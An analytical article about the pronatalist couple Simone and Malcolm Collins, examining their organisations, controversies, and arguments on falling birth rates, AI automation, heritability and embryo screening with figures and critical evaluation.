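# Simone and Malcolm Collins on falling birth rates and the risks of AI

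## Who the Collinses are and what they run

Simone and Malcolm Collins are an American married couple who campaign for higher birth rates and often speak about artificial intelligence. They are pronatalists, people who think society should encourage people to have more children. Pronatalists base their arguments mostly on the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. They compare it with the replacement rate of about 2.1 children per woman, which keeps a population stable without migration. The Collinses use "demographic collapse" to mean a decline fast enough to break economies and public services.

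The Collinses are the best-known figures in the pronatalist movement. The British anti-extremism group HOPE not hate sent an undercover reporter to meet them in 2023 and later described them, in *Breed or Die*, as the movement's "de facto spokespeople". In *Pronatalism is Desperate to Recruit Women Into its Bizarre Reality*, Baxter (2026) calls pronatalists "a small constituency rather than a mass movement" and attributes their importance to their allies on the American right.

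### Careers, books and organisations

Malcolm studied neuroscience at St Andrews and began his career in brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between a nervous system and a machine. He wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he left the field because he saw little hope of the recreational uses that interested him. Sensors outside the head get only a blurred signal, and implants provoke scar tissue that blocks them. He earned an MBA at Stanford and went into investing, including a period at TheVentures, a venture capital firm in South Korea. He dates his concern about birth rates to his time in that country, which has one of the lowest fertility rates in the world.

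Simone studied at George Washington University and Cambridge. She was managing director of Dialog, an invitation-only club that the investor Peter Thiel co-founded. The couple now run Travelmax, a wholesale corporate travel agency. Malcolm says they acquired their business through a search fund, in which investors back an entrepreneur to find, buy and manage an existing firm.

The Collinses have written five books together, the *Pragmatist's Guides*, on life, relationships, sexuality, governance and crafting religion. The governance volume appeared briefly on the Wall Street Journal's bestseller list in March 2023. On their podcast, *Based Camp*, they advertise the books at about a dollar each, with the proceeds going to charity. That low price presumably makes it easier to reach a bestseller list.

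Pronatalist.org is their advocacy non-profit. Simone told Holly Baxter of The Independent that they originally meant it for progressives, including gay couples, because progressives have the lowest birth rates and, unlike religious conservatives, had nobody working on the problem. By the time of that interview, published as *They became the internet's most hated couple with their pronatalist lifestyle*, the couple placed themselves on the "new right", a loose grouping of technology-minded conservatives, many of them former Democrats.

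The Collinses' intended audience is disputed. On a call with the undercover reporter in September 2023, Malcolm said that "in truth, we do target the elites unfortunately". He later told HOPE not hate that he had been describing a marketing strategy, in which ideas reach the wider public through influential people. That explanation covers only part of what he said, since on the same call he described the people in that narrow network as "also the people we want having kids".

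Their education project, the Collins Institute, grew out of dissatisfaction with American schools. On his forum profile, Malcolm says its purpose is to get secondary-school students into positions of "greater agency and influence well before college". By September 2026 the couple were telling Baxter that the future of education was AI teaching at home, from elementary age up to working age.

Most of their ideas now appear first on *Based Camp*, a podcast they publish almost daily on subjects from dating and sexuality to politics and theology. It had more than 35,000 followers, according to Baxter's profile in The Independent. Many of the titles are meant to provoke, as the couple admit. Malcolm told Baxter that they talk about selecting embryos for intelligence partly "to rile people up", because a story about cancer would not spread. A single provocative line from the podcast is therefore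 weak evidence of what they believe, and positions they have repeated over several years, or acted on, deserve more weight.

In 2024 Simone ran as a Republican for the 150th District of the Pennsylvania House of Representatives, a Montgomery County seat that Republicans had held until 2019. She lost to the Democrat, Joe Webster, by 17.5 points. After Donald Trump returned to the White House, the couple drafted several executive orders for his administration. According to Baxter, one would have given medals to mothers of six or more children. Others would have doubled the number of au pair visas, cut some daycare regulation, ended the tax penalty on marriage and relaxed the rules on car seats, which make it awkward to fit a third child in an ordinary car.

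### The tie to effective altruism

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the most useful ways of doing good, and many of its members prioritize AI risk. Malcolm introduced himself on its main online forum as "a long-time EA" who had only recently started posting there.

In his profile, Malcolm Collins made a narrower case for more births than the one he makes to the general public. He wanted to preserve the "EA sociological profile". If effective altruist ideas lead the people drawn to them to have fewer children, and if that temperament passes from parents to children, then each generation will contain fewer potential effective altruists and the movement will slowly die out. The weak point in this argument is that a movement can last a long time by recruiting other people's children, as the Collinses themselves say of the secular urban culture they oppose.

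Forum readers were not persuaded, at least at first. One commenter on the couple's long post about demographic collapse recorded its score as −38.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is close to the movement and organises grants to charities, was more receptive. A forum notice, *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021), describes its usual recipients as charities and university researchers working on "EA issues like existential risks". The fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) include $482,000 for the general support of Pronatalist.org, including a $50,000 advance. The money was to come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and go through the Pragmatist Foundation, the charity behind the couple's books.

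The list has 28 recipients and adds up to roughly $9.5 million. Pronatalist.org's grant was the sixth largest, at about 5% of the total. The largest, $2,179,000, was for the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. AI Impacts was listed for $546,000 and the Fund for Alignment Research for $524,000. Some of the grants did not concern AI. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters was to get $427,000, and the Center for Election Science, which promotes changes to voting methods, was to get $437,000.

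The Survival and Flourishing Fund states that the results do not represent the average opinion of the six people who advised on the round, so the grant is not their collective judgment or that of effective altruists in general. Each adviser stated how much value they saw in further money for each applicant, and the fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one adviser was excited about. However, advisers could publicly disown a grant they objected to, and none did so in this round. The fund also warned that some of the listed grants might fall through, so $482,000 is the recommended amount, and Tallinn may not have paid all of it.

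### NatalCon and its speakers

The movement's main gathering is the Natal Conference, or NatalCon, in Austin, Texas. Its organiser, Kevin Dolan, is a father of six who left a data science job in 2021 after his anonymous Twitter account was exposed, according to the Texas public radio station KTTZ (2025). HOPE not hate identify him as an activist in DezNat, a far-right Mormon movement.

Press reports up to late 2026 describe two meetings. The first, on 1 December 2023, drew a "hundred-odd" people, according to Politico's *The Far Right's Campaign to Explode the Population* (2024). The second was on 28 and 29 March 2025 at a University of Texas conference centre. About 200 people came, and tickets sold out at $1,000 each, according to The Free Press' *How Did Having Babies Become Right*.

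Accounts of the crowd differ. The economist Bryan Caplan, who spoke there in 2025, wrote in Bet On It's *Reflections on Natal-Con* that the people he met were thoughtful, friendly and "surprisingly apolitical", and that at least a fifth of them had more children than his own four. A guest quoted by the NZ Herald thought the opening reception looked heavily male; the organisers said that four women due to speak had dropped out because of pregnancy or a sick child. Dolan told the lunch audience that Elon Musk, JD Vance and others in the Trump administration cared about demographic decline, and that ideas from the conference could now get a hearing that would have been impossible a year earlier.

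The Collinses spoke at the first meeting, where the host introduced them as "good friends of ours". Most of their talk, transcribed as Collins and Collins (2023), was about culture. They said that conservatives have more children than progressives within a country, but that among countries of similar wealth, the more conservative ones have fewer. They concluded that pronatalists should stop trying to reform society at large and instead build communities that their own grandchildren will want to stay in. They saw a threat to such communities in what they call the "urban monoculture", which has too few children to sustain itself and survives by drawing in the children of others. They proposed an alliance against it among groups with little else in common, and pointed to the traditionalist Catholics, atheists and ultra-Orthodox Jews in the room.

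An alliance on those terms has no obvious rule for whom to exclude, and most criticism of NatalCon has been about that. On 4 September 2023, three months before the first meeting, Jason Wilson reported in The Guardian that some speakers had links to far-right eugenicists, people who want to improve a population's inherited traits by influencing who has children. In Ms. Magazine's *'Babies Are Good. More Babies Are Better'* (2023), Heidi Beirich of the Global Project on Hate and Extremism said it was unsurprising to see "eugenicist types and white nationalists joining forces" at such an event.

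The conference's speakers and guests gave critics more to object to. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Charles Haywood, a businessman who founded a shampoo company, told the audience that women in general should not have careers and that those who do "should be socially stigmatized". Haywood sponsored the 2025 event but did not speak at it. Another speaker in 2023 was Charles Cornish-Dale, who writes as Raw Egg Nationalist and has called for the deportation of legal migrants. Jared Taylor, a prominent American white nationalist, attended as a guest.

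The Collinses have publicly rejected racism more than once. One episode of their podcast is titled "Scientific Racism is for Midwits (as is Ethno-Nationalism)". Malcolm told HOPE not hate that he had not known Taylor would be there, that the couple never turn down an invitation to speak, and that nobody can talk racists out of their views without exposing them to other ideas. He also said he had persuaded several far-right extremists to change their views, but would not name any.

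Sharing a platform with someone is poor evidence of agreeing with him, and Malcolm's reply is reasonable in the case of Taylor. It is weaker in the case of the speakers, because The Guardian had published its report on them well before the event. It is no defense in the case of Edward Dutton, a writer who argues that racial differences in school performance are genetic, because the Collinses chose to have him on their own show and Malcolm recommended one of his books to their audience. When HOPE not hate quoted a racist passage from the book, Malcolm said they had not known about it and regretted the recommendation. The evidence fits a couple who do not hold white nationalist views but take little care over whom they promote.

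The second conference revived the argument over speakers. The Austin Chronicle's *Eugenics Controversy Looms Over Natal Conference at UT's AT&T Center* (2025) reported that the programme included advocates of genetic selection and of pseudoscience that seeks to legitimise racism. A small group of protesters stood outside the opening reception with signs that equated natalism with Nazism.

### Techno-Puritanism

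The Collinses have founded a religion, following their own advice to build a durable culture. They call it Techno-Puritanism, and an earlier name was "secular Calvinism". Calvinists believe that God has chosen in advance who will be saved. The couple's books present a secular version of this idea, in which whether a person becomes virtuous and productive is "predetermined".

The Collinses are atheists, but they wanted a religion because of how they explain falling fertility. They argue that children once added to a family's income and now mostly reduce it, so people need a reason beyond their own comfort to have three or four. Religion used to provide one, but belief is fading even among young conservatives. Malcolm also thinks that friction with outsiders helps keep children in the faith. He told Baxter that groups such as Orthodox Jews "almost engineer conflict" with the surrounding culture,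 and a child who is teased elsewhere for dressing differently comes to feel better about home. Techno-Puritanism therefore has its own holidays and customs, and Simone describes the family culture as deliberately "weird".

The theology of the Collinses' religion has changed quickly. In 2024 the couple described the religion as "intentionally constructed" and "technically atheist". By 2025 they said they believed in a God who is real but lives "at a different point in time", and they called this belief central to their outlook. They treat two works as divinely inspired scripture: the Bible and *The Martyrdom of Man*, an 1872 history of humanity by the British explorer William Winwood Reade.

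Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Collinses converted or only changed their vocabulary. A God who exists at another time is quite different from the God of most churches, and the couple had a practical motive for coming to believe in one, since they had argued that religion raises birth rates. Their later writing suggests that they mean human followers to take the belief seriously. They publish their doctrine in a series of "tracts", and the eleventh, which proposes a pact between humans and AIs, is written for AI systems. According to the description on *Based Camp*, this version leaves out "human-centric elements" such as mandatory belief in a personal God.

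## Why they say falling birth rates threaten civilisation, and whether automation answers them

The Collinses made their fullest case in a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They argued that rich countries took on pensions, debts and infrastructure expecting growth, and will be unable to pay for them if the population shrinks quickly enough.

### The arithmetic of 0.7

Their main example is South Korea, which they expected to reach 0.7 children per woman within two years. About half of any 100 people are women, so at that rate 100 people have 35 children. Those 35 have about 12 children, who in turn have about four. The Collinses complained that people picture population decline as a straight line when it compounds. They also admitted that any trend looks like a crisis if you extend it forever, and said they extended this one only to show what a rate of 0.7 means.

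The forecast was close. South Korea's rate bottomed out at 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024 and 0.80 in 2025, according to The Star's *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (2026). It has since climbed faster. The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) gives a rate of 0.9 for the third quarter of 2026 and reports that births in the first nine months rose 14.3% from a year earlier, the sharpest rise since records began in 1981. At a steady 0.9, 100 Koreans would have about nine great-grandchildren, twice as many as in the Collinses' example. The country is still shrinking, though. Xinhua's *S. Korea's births rise for 27th month in September* (2026) reports 29,818 deaths and 25,113 births in September.

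The recovery may not last. The Korean statistics ministry credits more marriages, a larger population in their thirties and warmer attitudes to having children. That population will shrink as smaller generations reach their thirties, and research cited by KIHASA, a Korean policy institute, suggests that some couples were catching up on weddings and births they had postponed during the pandemic. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) looks at 55 countries and territories whose fertility rates were below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them the rate later rose by at least 0.2, but 32 have since dropped back below 1.5.

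The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) put the chance that world population will peak this century at 80%, with the peak expected in the mid-2080s at around 10.3 billion people. The economists Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think the peak will come much sooner and conclude that global fertility is probably below replacement already. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that they expect a peak of about 9 billion around 2056.

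Part of the disagreement is over very small differences. *Human Extinction* (2025) lists three current estimates of the world fertility rate, from 2.2 to 2.29. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick put the global replacement rate at about 2.2, above the usual 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries. They also have some evidence that the UN is too optimistic, since recent data from 37 countries show 9.3% fewer births than it had projected.

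The Collinses were right about the direction, but some of their dates were on the early side. They wrote that China would have half its current population within 45 years. AP's *World population is projected to grow* reports a UN projection that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, a slightly larger loss over about 75 years.

### City budgets and Detroit

A shrinking population leads to broken services because a city's revenue falls while its fixed costs don't. Suppose a city raises 100 in revenue and owes 50 of it in pensions, benefits and debt payments, which is roughly where the Collinses say Detroit stood when it went bankrupt. It has 50 left for police, roads and schools. If revenue falls by 30%, the city still owes 50 and has only 20 left for services, a drop of 60%. These obligations caused little concern while cities were growing, because growth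 shrinks their share of the budget. If revenue rises to 150, the same 50 takes up only a third of it.

The example has some basis in real budgets. In their 2025 podcast episode *What Does A Birth Rate Collapse Future Look Like?*, the Collinses said that pension debt and benefits make up 44 to 47% of the New York police department's total costs. They also describe a feedback loop in which services get worse, the wealthy leave, and services get worse again because the wealthy pay a large share of the taxes.

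They cite Detroit as evidence that this can happen. The city lost around 600,000 residents between 1950 and 1980, and more afterwards. When it went bankrupt, it owed $18 billion, half of it to current and former workers, and it still had to maintain streets, sewers and power lines past empty lots. It raised property taxes to the highest level in the country and planned to bulldoze about a fifth of the city. Malcolm says the houses fell into ruin because nobody pays to maintain an asset they expect to lose value. Cheap housing therefore does not stay habitable for long, and in the 2025 episode he said abandoned houses in Detroit turned to rubble in around 15 years.

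The Collinses concede that Detroit differs in an important way. It lost its industry first, and people left because the jobs had gone. Low birth rates instead cause a shortage of workers, which ought to push wages up. Detroit's taxpayers could also escape by moving to a suburb, whereas leaving a country is much harder. On the other hand, Detroit was part of a large and growing economy that could help it, and a shrinking country is not. Detroit is therefore decent evidence of what happens to a city that owes money to more people than it can tax, but much weaker evidence on whether low birth rates will put whole countries in that position.

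### Does productivity make up the difference?

The Collinses treat the economy as the number of workers multiplied by productivity per worker, and they say that productivity grows linearly while population falls exponentially. If both claims were true, the economy would eventually shrink, because a compounding decline always overtakes a fixed yearly gain.

The formula is fine, but productivity has not grown linearly. In Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust*, Fernández-Villaverde says American labour productivity has grown at about 2% a year for over a century. Growth at a steady percentage compounds too, so the outcome depends on which rate is larger.

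The table below assumes productivity growth of 1.5% a year, generations of 30 years and no migration. The last two columns also assume that everyone works from 20 to 65 and dies at 85, and that the fertility rate has stayed constant long enough for the age structure to settle.

| Fertility rate | Workforce, per year | Total output, per year | Retirees per 100 workers | Share of wages needed to pay retirees half the average wage |
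|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0% | +1.5% | 44 | 22% |
| 1.5 | −1.1% | +0.4% | 63 | 32% |
| 0.7 | −3.6% | −2.1% | 134 | 67% |

At a fertility rate of 1.5, roughly the EU's when the Collinses wrote, the economy still grows slowly, so their argument fails for most of the countries they apply it to. It holds at a rate of 0.7, where total output falls by about 2% a year.

A fall in total output need not make anyone poorer, because fewer people share it. Ageing does reduce output per person, because a smaller share of the population works (41% in the bottom row, against 53% in the top one). But this is a one-off loss of about a quarter, and productivity growth of 1.5% a year makes it up in roughly 18 years. The pension bill is harder to deal with, because no government could easily take two thirds of wages for retirees alone. Governments could raise the retirement age, or link pensions to prices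 so that pensions fall behind wages. Simone doubts that American governments will do either, because older voters will not vote to cut their own services. She expects governments to print money instead.

Growth also changes the city example. At a fertility rate of 1.5, the workforce takes about 32 years to shrink by 30%. By then each worker produces 60% more, so if taxes take the same share of output, revenue rises to 112 instead of falling to 70. At a fertility rate of 0.7, the same loss takes less than ten years and revenue falls to about 81. If its obligations have stayed at 50, the city has 31 left to spend, which is more than the 20 in the Collinses' version but still a serious cut from the 50 it had at the start.

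All of this assumes that low birth rates do not affect productivity growth, but the historical evidence suggests that they have raised it. The MIT Stone Center's *Birth Rates and Economic Growth* (2026) summarises research by the economist Daron Acemoglu and co-authors on the period since 1950. Across countries, a birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 22% more output per working-age adult 40 years later, enough to leave total output unchanged. This seems to happen because firms short of young workers invest in replacing them. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*, countries with lower birth rates filed more patents in labour-saving fields such as automation. Their capital stocks also rose, which is evidence against the Collinses' prediction that people in a shrinking economy will stop investing.

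This is good evidence against the idea that any fall in births hurts the economy, but weaker evidence about extreme cases. A percentage point here means ten fewer births a year per 1,000 people. South Korea had only five births per 1,000 people in 2025, so it has already been through most of the fall associated with those gains. Output per working-age adult also leaves out retired people, and supporting them is the main problem at a fertility rate of 0.7.

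So far South Korea has coped. An interviewer for Works in Progress told Fernández-Villaverde that the country's working-age population had dropped by about two million in six years, while output kept growing and government borrowing stayed cheap. He replied that South Korea was "doing well, but much worse than in the past".

Productivity growth may itself depend on population, which is more worrying in the long run. *Pronatalism as Macroeconomic Policy* summarises the economist Charles Jones's argument that growth comes from new ideas, and that a smaller population has fewer researchers to produce them. This would have been a better basis for the Collinses' case than linear productivity. If Jones is right, the 1.5% in the table is not a safe assumption.

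### Immigration

A country short of workers can also admit them from abroad. The Collinses' better objection is that this works only while other countries have people to spare, and that the birth rate in Latin America, long the main source of immigrants to the United States, has itself fallen below replacement level. In 2022 they also argued that "importing" Africans to support elderly white and Asian populations would be exploitative. Forum readers pointed out that this ignored people who choose to move.

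By 2025 Malcolm had a harsher version of the argument. He said a government that relies on immigrants must either erase their culture, which he called cultural genocide, or plan to replace the existing population. This leaves out the usual outcome, in which immigrants keep some of their customs and their children adopt many local ones, without anybody planning either. The argument about the supply of migrants is sound, but it becomes pressing for a single country only when willing migrants run out, and most rich countries still turn many away.

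### Why they gave up on legislation

The Collinses founded Pronatalist.org partly to interest policymakers in birth rates, but moved away from legislation after looking at the results and rating government policy's chance of success as low. Hungary's incentives had generally been judged a failure, they wrote, and Poland's had raised births by 6% at most. Cheap childcare helped a little. The one policy they thought had clearly worked was a Soviet tax on people without children, which no elected government could copy. They estimated that a policy would have to raise fertility by at least 25% over the long term to be worth relying on.

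Even that threshold is low for the countries with the lowest fertility rates. A 25% increase would raise a country's rate from 1.68 children per woman to replacement level, but it would raise South Korea's only from 0.8 to 1.0.

Recent research mostly supports their pessimism. Kearney and Levine's *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?* (2025) attributes the decline less to costs or policies than to "shifting priorities", meaning that parenthood has become less central to adult life. *The Downside of Fertility* (2025), by the Nobel laureate Goldin, puts more weight on a mismatch between women who want careers and men who gain from traditional roles. She argues that birth policies do not address this mismatch, and that the spikes in births some of them caused, such as the one after Romania suddenly banned abortion in 1967, rarely lasted. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that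 none of the usual explanations fits the worldwide pattern. They conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026).

Singapore is at best suggestive evidence that financial incentives do not raise birth rates, though people often cite it as proof. Aris notes that its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025, and that the government has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year. But governments spend more on incentives when births are falling, so the spending will tend to look useless even if births would have fallen further without it.

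Marriages in South Korea fell 11.7% in September 2026. The ministry said this was partly because couples were waiting for financial support due to start the following year. Money evidently affects when people marry, but it is much harder to tell whether it affects how many children they end up having.

After giving up on policy, the Collinses put their hopes in artificial wombs and in new cultures that value large families. They thought both were likely to succeed but could turn out badly. If Kearney and Levine are right about priorities, culture is a sensible place to look, but the Collinses had no trial of a designed culture to compare with the failed policies. They also returned to policy later, drafting executive orders for the Trump administration. Small effects can still be worth having, since the move from 0.7 to 0.9 doubled the number of great-grandchildren.

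### AI as a substitute for workers

One reader of the 2022 post objected that AI would probably make demographic collapse irrelevant. The Collinses had partly anticipated this, writing that earlier technology raised productivity per worker, whereas AI can also add to the number of workers and need only copy the part of a person that contributes to the economy. They added that population decline will not matter if AI alignment fails. But they refused to rely on AI as a solution, replying that people could say "AI can fix it" about almost anything, including climate change.

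In 2022, this was a fair answer to anyone who wanted to ignore the problem. It is less convincing as a reason to campaign for births, because a child born in 2026 will need support until starting full-time work in the mid-2040s. The extra births can therefore rescue public finances only if AI has still not replaced large numbers of workers by then.

At a fertility rate of 0.7, productivity would have to grow by about 3.7% a year to hold total output steady. If it grows by 1.5% without AI, AI has to supply the other 2.2 percentage points. That would be very fast by historical standards, but it would require much less than replacing everyone.

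By 2025 the Collinses were taking the possibility much more seriously. In the podcast episode Malcolm imagined the world 150 years from now. If AI does not become capable enough in time, people will explore decaying cities where a building might fall on them. If it does, machines may keep repairing every road and building as a matter of routine, and drones will police cities that are nearly empty apart from a busy Orthodox Jewish quarter. Most of the economic case no longer applies in the second scenario, because the lights stay on and the roads are maintained. The remaining complaint is about how few people are left and which groups they come from.

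Malcolm also expects AI to make some countries rich and leave others behind. He thinks a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, might arrive only in China and the United States, because no other country will have large AI companies to tax. Simone doubts that governments can deliver even that. She points to South Africa, where the state promised people housing and many townships still lack electricity or running water. She also thinks that in some ways AI will make things worse for people, and sooner, since data centres compete with households for power and clean water, and their owners can afford lobbyists.

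Simone has a point about electricity. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency's World Energy Outlook projected that data centres' electricity consumption would double by 2030. It also found that planned projects in Texas and Northern Virginia, both of which she lists as strained, far exceed what the local grids can support. Much of the other evidence in the episode has little to do with birth rates. The Collinses cite insurers leaving Florida and California, blackouts in Lima and understaffed American police forces as signs that the collapse has begun, but Simone herself attributes much of the insurance and power trouble to wildfires and hurricanes.

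Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI has started to replace some workers, though not yet on the scale needed to offset a fertility rate of 0.7. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Even in call centres, where chatbots are an obvious substitute for staff, global employment was only 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. By comparison, a country with a fertility rate of 0.7 loses 3.6% of its whole workforce every year. The employment figures probably understate what AI can do, since firms take time to reorganise and some use it to produce more with the same staff.

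AI has advanced most in office work, but an ageing country needs nurses, carers and people to repair the sewers. Malcolm's empty but well-kept cities depend on robots that can do physical work cheaply, and improving chatbots does not produce such robots.

Automation would not solve the pension problem by itself, because most public pensions rely heavily on taxes on wages, and work done by machines produces no wages to tax. Malcolm is right that this favours countries with AI companies to tax, but he overstates the advantage. A country without them can still tax what its residents buy, wherever the company that made it is based, and use the money to pay its pensioners.

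## Inherited traits and embryo screening

Even if AI kept pensions paid and roads repaired, the Collinses would still worry about who remained. They argue that a culture with few children loses both members and the inherited dispositions that drew people to it, a point Malcolm has made about effective altruism.

### Running out of converts

The Collinses think that a culture that relies on recruiting other people's children will find recruitment harder with each generation. Suppose a secular city attracts the more open-minded children of strict religious families, and these converts have one child or none, while the siblings who stayed have five. If open-mindedness is partly genetic, the next generation of religious children will be slightly harder to convert. In a 2023 interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Why are birth rates plummeting?*, Simone said such a culture infects its converts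 with a "sterilizing meme" and so removes the people most open to it from the gene pool.

Malcolm admits that genes are a poor guide to how any one person turns out. He compares people to sheets of paper that each have a 60% chance of carrying a blue dot. Nobody can reliably guess whether a particular sheet has a dot, but about 600 in every 1,000 will. The statistics are right as long as the 60% stays the same, but it may not for politics, because genes that incline people toward a party today could incline them elsewhere once the party changes.

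The process is plausible but probably slow. Breeders estimate how far a trait moves in one generation by multiplying its heritability, the share of the variation that genes account for, by the gap between the average person and the average parent, counting each parent once per child. The Collinses cite twin research that puts the heritability of political affiliation at around 40%. With a gap of a tenth of a standard deviation, the trait would move 0.04 standard deviations per generation and take about 750 years to move a full standard deviation.

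Families can change a population faster than that when upbringing is included. The Collinses cited a 2020 study by Vogl and Freese, who calculated that conservatives' larger families had raised the number of American adults opposed to same-sex marriage by 17% between 2004 and 2018, from 46.9 million to 54.8 million. But public support for same-sex marriage rose strongly over the same years, so persuasion still had a larger effect than births.

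Malcolm is also more alarmed about intelligence than the evidence warrants. He has said that IQ is falling by about 0.2 points a year. HOPE not hate traced the figure to a study of American university students, whose average fell because more people were going to university. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, uses genetic research in Iceland to estimate a decline of 0.3 points a decade, about a seventh of Malcolm's rate. At that rate, the average American would have an IQ of 97.5 in 2100. The geneticist Adam Rutherford told HOPE not hate that he had seen no meaningful data showing such a genetic decline.

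### The unpublished survey analysis

The Collinses commissioned their own analysis of which traits are associated with large families. Pronatalist.org paid Mohammed Ali Alvi, a researcher at the Mayo Clinic, to analyse data from Spencer Greenberg's organisation Clearer Thinking. The data came from a large study of political affiliation that also recorded how many children people had.

The analysis linked large families most strongly to a cluster of attitudes that academics call far-right authoritarianism, though Malcolm says it is almost as common on the far left. He describes it as an instinct to dehumanise outsiders. The couple had expected religious fervour to predict large families, a prospect that did not trouble them much because they think religious extremism has sometimes done good. They concluded from the analysis that future Americans would be more tribal and dogmatic and more drawn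 to strict hierarchies, and called this future an "ISIS-ocracy". Malcolm says the result made them "firebrands" on birth rates.

They deserve credit for reporting a result that went against their hypothesis, but it is weak evidence about future generations. They put the data online but lacked the funds to publish a paper, so no journal's reviewers have checked the method. A survey also cannot separate the effect of attitudes on family size from the reverse, and parenthood may well make people warier of strangers. Age could produce the same pattern, since older people have had more time to have children and may hold more traditional views.

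The genetic part of the prediction comes from separate twin studies. Even if authoritarian attitudes are 40% heritable, their link with family size could come entirely from the 60% of variation that isn't genetic, in which case the next generation's genes would not change.

### Eight children for eleven generations

The Collinses think very few families would be enough to reverse the decline. They say that if they have eight children, and every descendant does the same for eleven generations, their descendants will outnumber everyone now alive. The arithmetic is right, since 8^11 is about 8.6 billion. At 30 years a generation, this would take 330 years.

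The calculation assumes that every descendant has children with an outsider, which the couple acknowledge cannot go on forever. It also assumes that nobody leaves. The table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| Share who leave, per generation | Members after 11 generations if all marry outsiders | If all marry each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.6 billion | 8.4 million |
| 15% | 1.4 billion | 1.4 million |
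| 50% | 4.2 million | 4,096 |
| 80% | 176 | none |

The bottom row matters because the Collinses themselves report Alexander's estimate that 80% of children leave Quiverfull, a conservative Christian movement whose families often have ten or more children. Those who leave would still be descendants, but they would not carry on the culture.

The Collinses reply that selection will make later generations more loyal, since the children who stay are the ones who pass on their temperament. The Amish offer some support, as 10 to 15% of young Amish have left in recent years, compared with perhaps 18 to 24% in the past. But the decline may also have happened because Amish communities became better places to stay.

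The Collinses' own family is a harder case than the Amish, who descend mostly from about 200 people who lived in the 18th century and have had many generations to lose their dissenters. The Collinses are starting a new culture, and they want to show that it can have many children while staying open to outside ideas. By their own theory, openness is the trait that makes children leave. They partly accept this, and say they would be glad if their children built a better culture of their own. They plan an "index" in which families record their traditions and how well they worked, so that later generations can borrow from one another. This approach may well be a good way to raise children, but it makes the eleven-generation forecast even less reliable.

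### Choosing an embryo

The Collinses also try to influence directly which traits their children inherit, by screening embryos during IVF. Hormones first ripen several eggs at once. A doctor collects the eggs, and the clinic fertilises them and grows the embryos for about five days. An embryologist then takes a few cells from each embryo's outer layer, the part that would become the placenta, and a laboratory reads the cells' DNA at many thousands of points.

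Clinics have long used such biopsies to look for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Polygenic scores are newer. For each variant, the testing company multiplies the number of copies the embryo has (none, one or two) by the variant's effect, as estimated from studies of adults. It then adds up the results to get the embryo's score for one disease or trait. The parents compare scores and choose which embryo to transfer. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* gives an example, based on one company's claims, in which choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five cuts the chance of type 2 diabetes from the average person's 30% to 20%.

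The Collinses have used polygenic risk scores starting with their third child. According to a Bloomberg report carried in South China Morning Post's *Polygenic risk scores*, they tested for risks including heart disease, cancer, diabetes and schizophrenia. HOPE not hate reports that they considered disease but put IQ first, and that Malcolm said they would never choose a child "less privileged in IQ" than either parent. Brown and Martschenko (2024) write in *Silicon Valley’s tech elite want to make superbabies. They shouldn’t* that the couple select against "mental health-related stuff" but do not rule out embryos they think are predisposed to autism.

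### How much there is to gain

A short formula gives the average gain from choosing the highest-scoring of n embryos:

gain = i(n) × σ × √(R²/2)

Here i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 1.163 for five embryos and 1.539 for ten, so doubling the number of embryos adds only about a third to the gain. The trait's standard deviation, σ, is 15 points for IQ. R² is the share of the variation between people that the score explains. The formula halves R² because scores vary only about half as much among one couple's embryos as among unrelated people.

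With five embryos and an R² of 5%, the expected gain is 1.163 × 15 × 0.158, or about 2.8 IQ points. This is small compared with the ordinary differences between siblings. If siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5, the chosen embryo would have a higher IQ than a randomly conceived sibling only about 57% of the time. Malcolm cannot keep his promise about IQ with any current test. If parents gave equal weight to five unrelated traits, the expected gain would fall to 1.2 IQ points.

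Even 2.8 points is probably too high for a score with an R² of 5%, because scores predict less well within families. Researchers build these scores by comparing adults from different homes. People with high-scoring genes tend to have high-scoring parents, who may also have given them more books and better schools, so part of the score's correlation with IQ may reflect upbringing. One couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so these advantages would not differ between them. If half of the correlation came from such advantages, the gain would fall to 1.4 points.

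But the best scores have improved. In 2025 Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, published a study that tested its new intelligence score within families. Kirkegaard reported the results in Aporia, a magazine that HOPE not hate describes as a scientific racism outlet. The score explains 16% of the variation in cognitive ability in the UK Biobank, a large health database, and it predicts better than earlier scores both among unrelated people and within families. At 16%, the formula gives 4.9 points from five embryos, before any reduction for weaker prediction within families. Herasight stands to gain from the result, but comparing siblings is the right test.

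The possible gain from selection is also limited. *Embryo selection*, an older cost-benefit analysis, estimated that the best of ten embryos would gain 9 IQ points if scores captured all the variation in intelligence that common genetic variants then appeared to explain, about 33%. Few couples have ten embryos to choose from, and *What embryo selection can’t do (yet)* argues that parents cannot make enough for selection on anything beyond the essentials to matter much.

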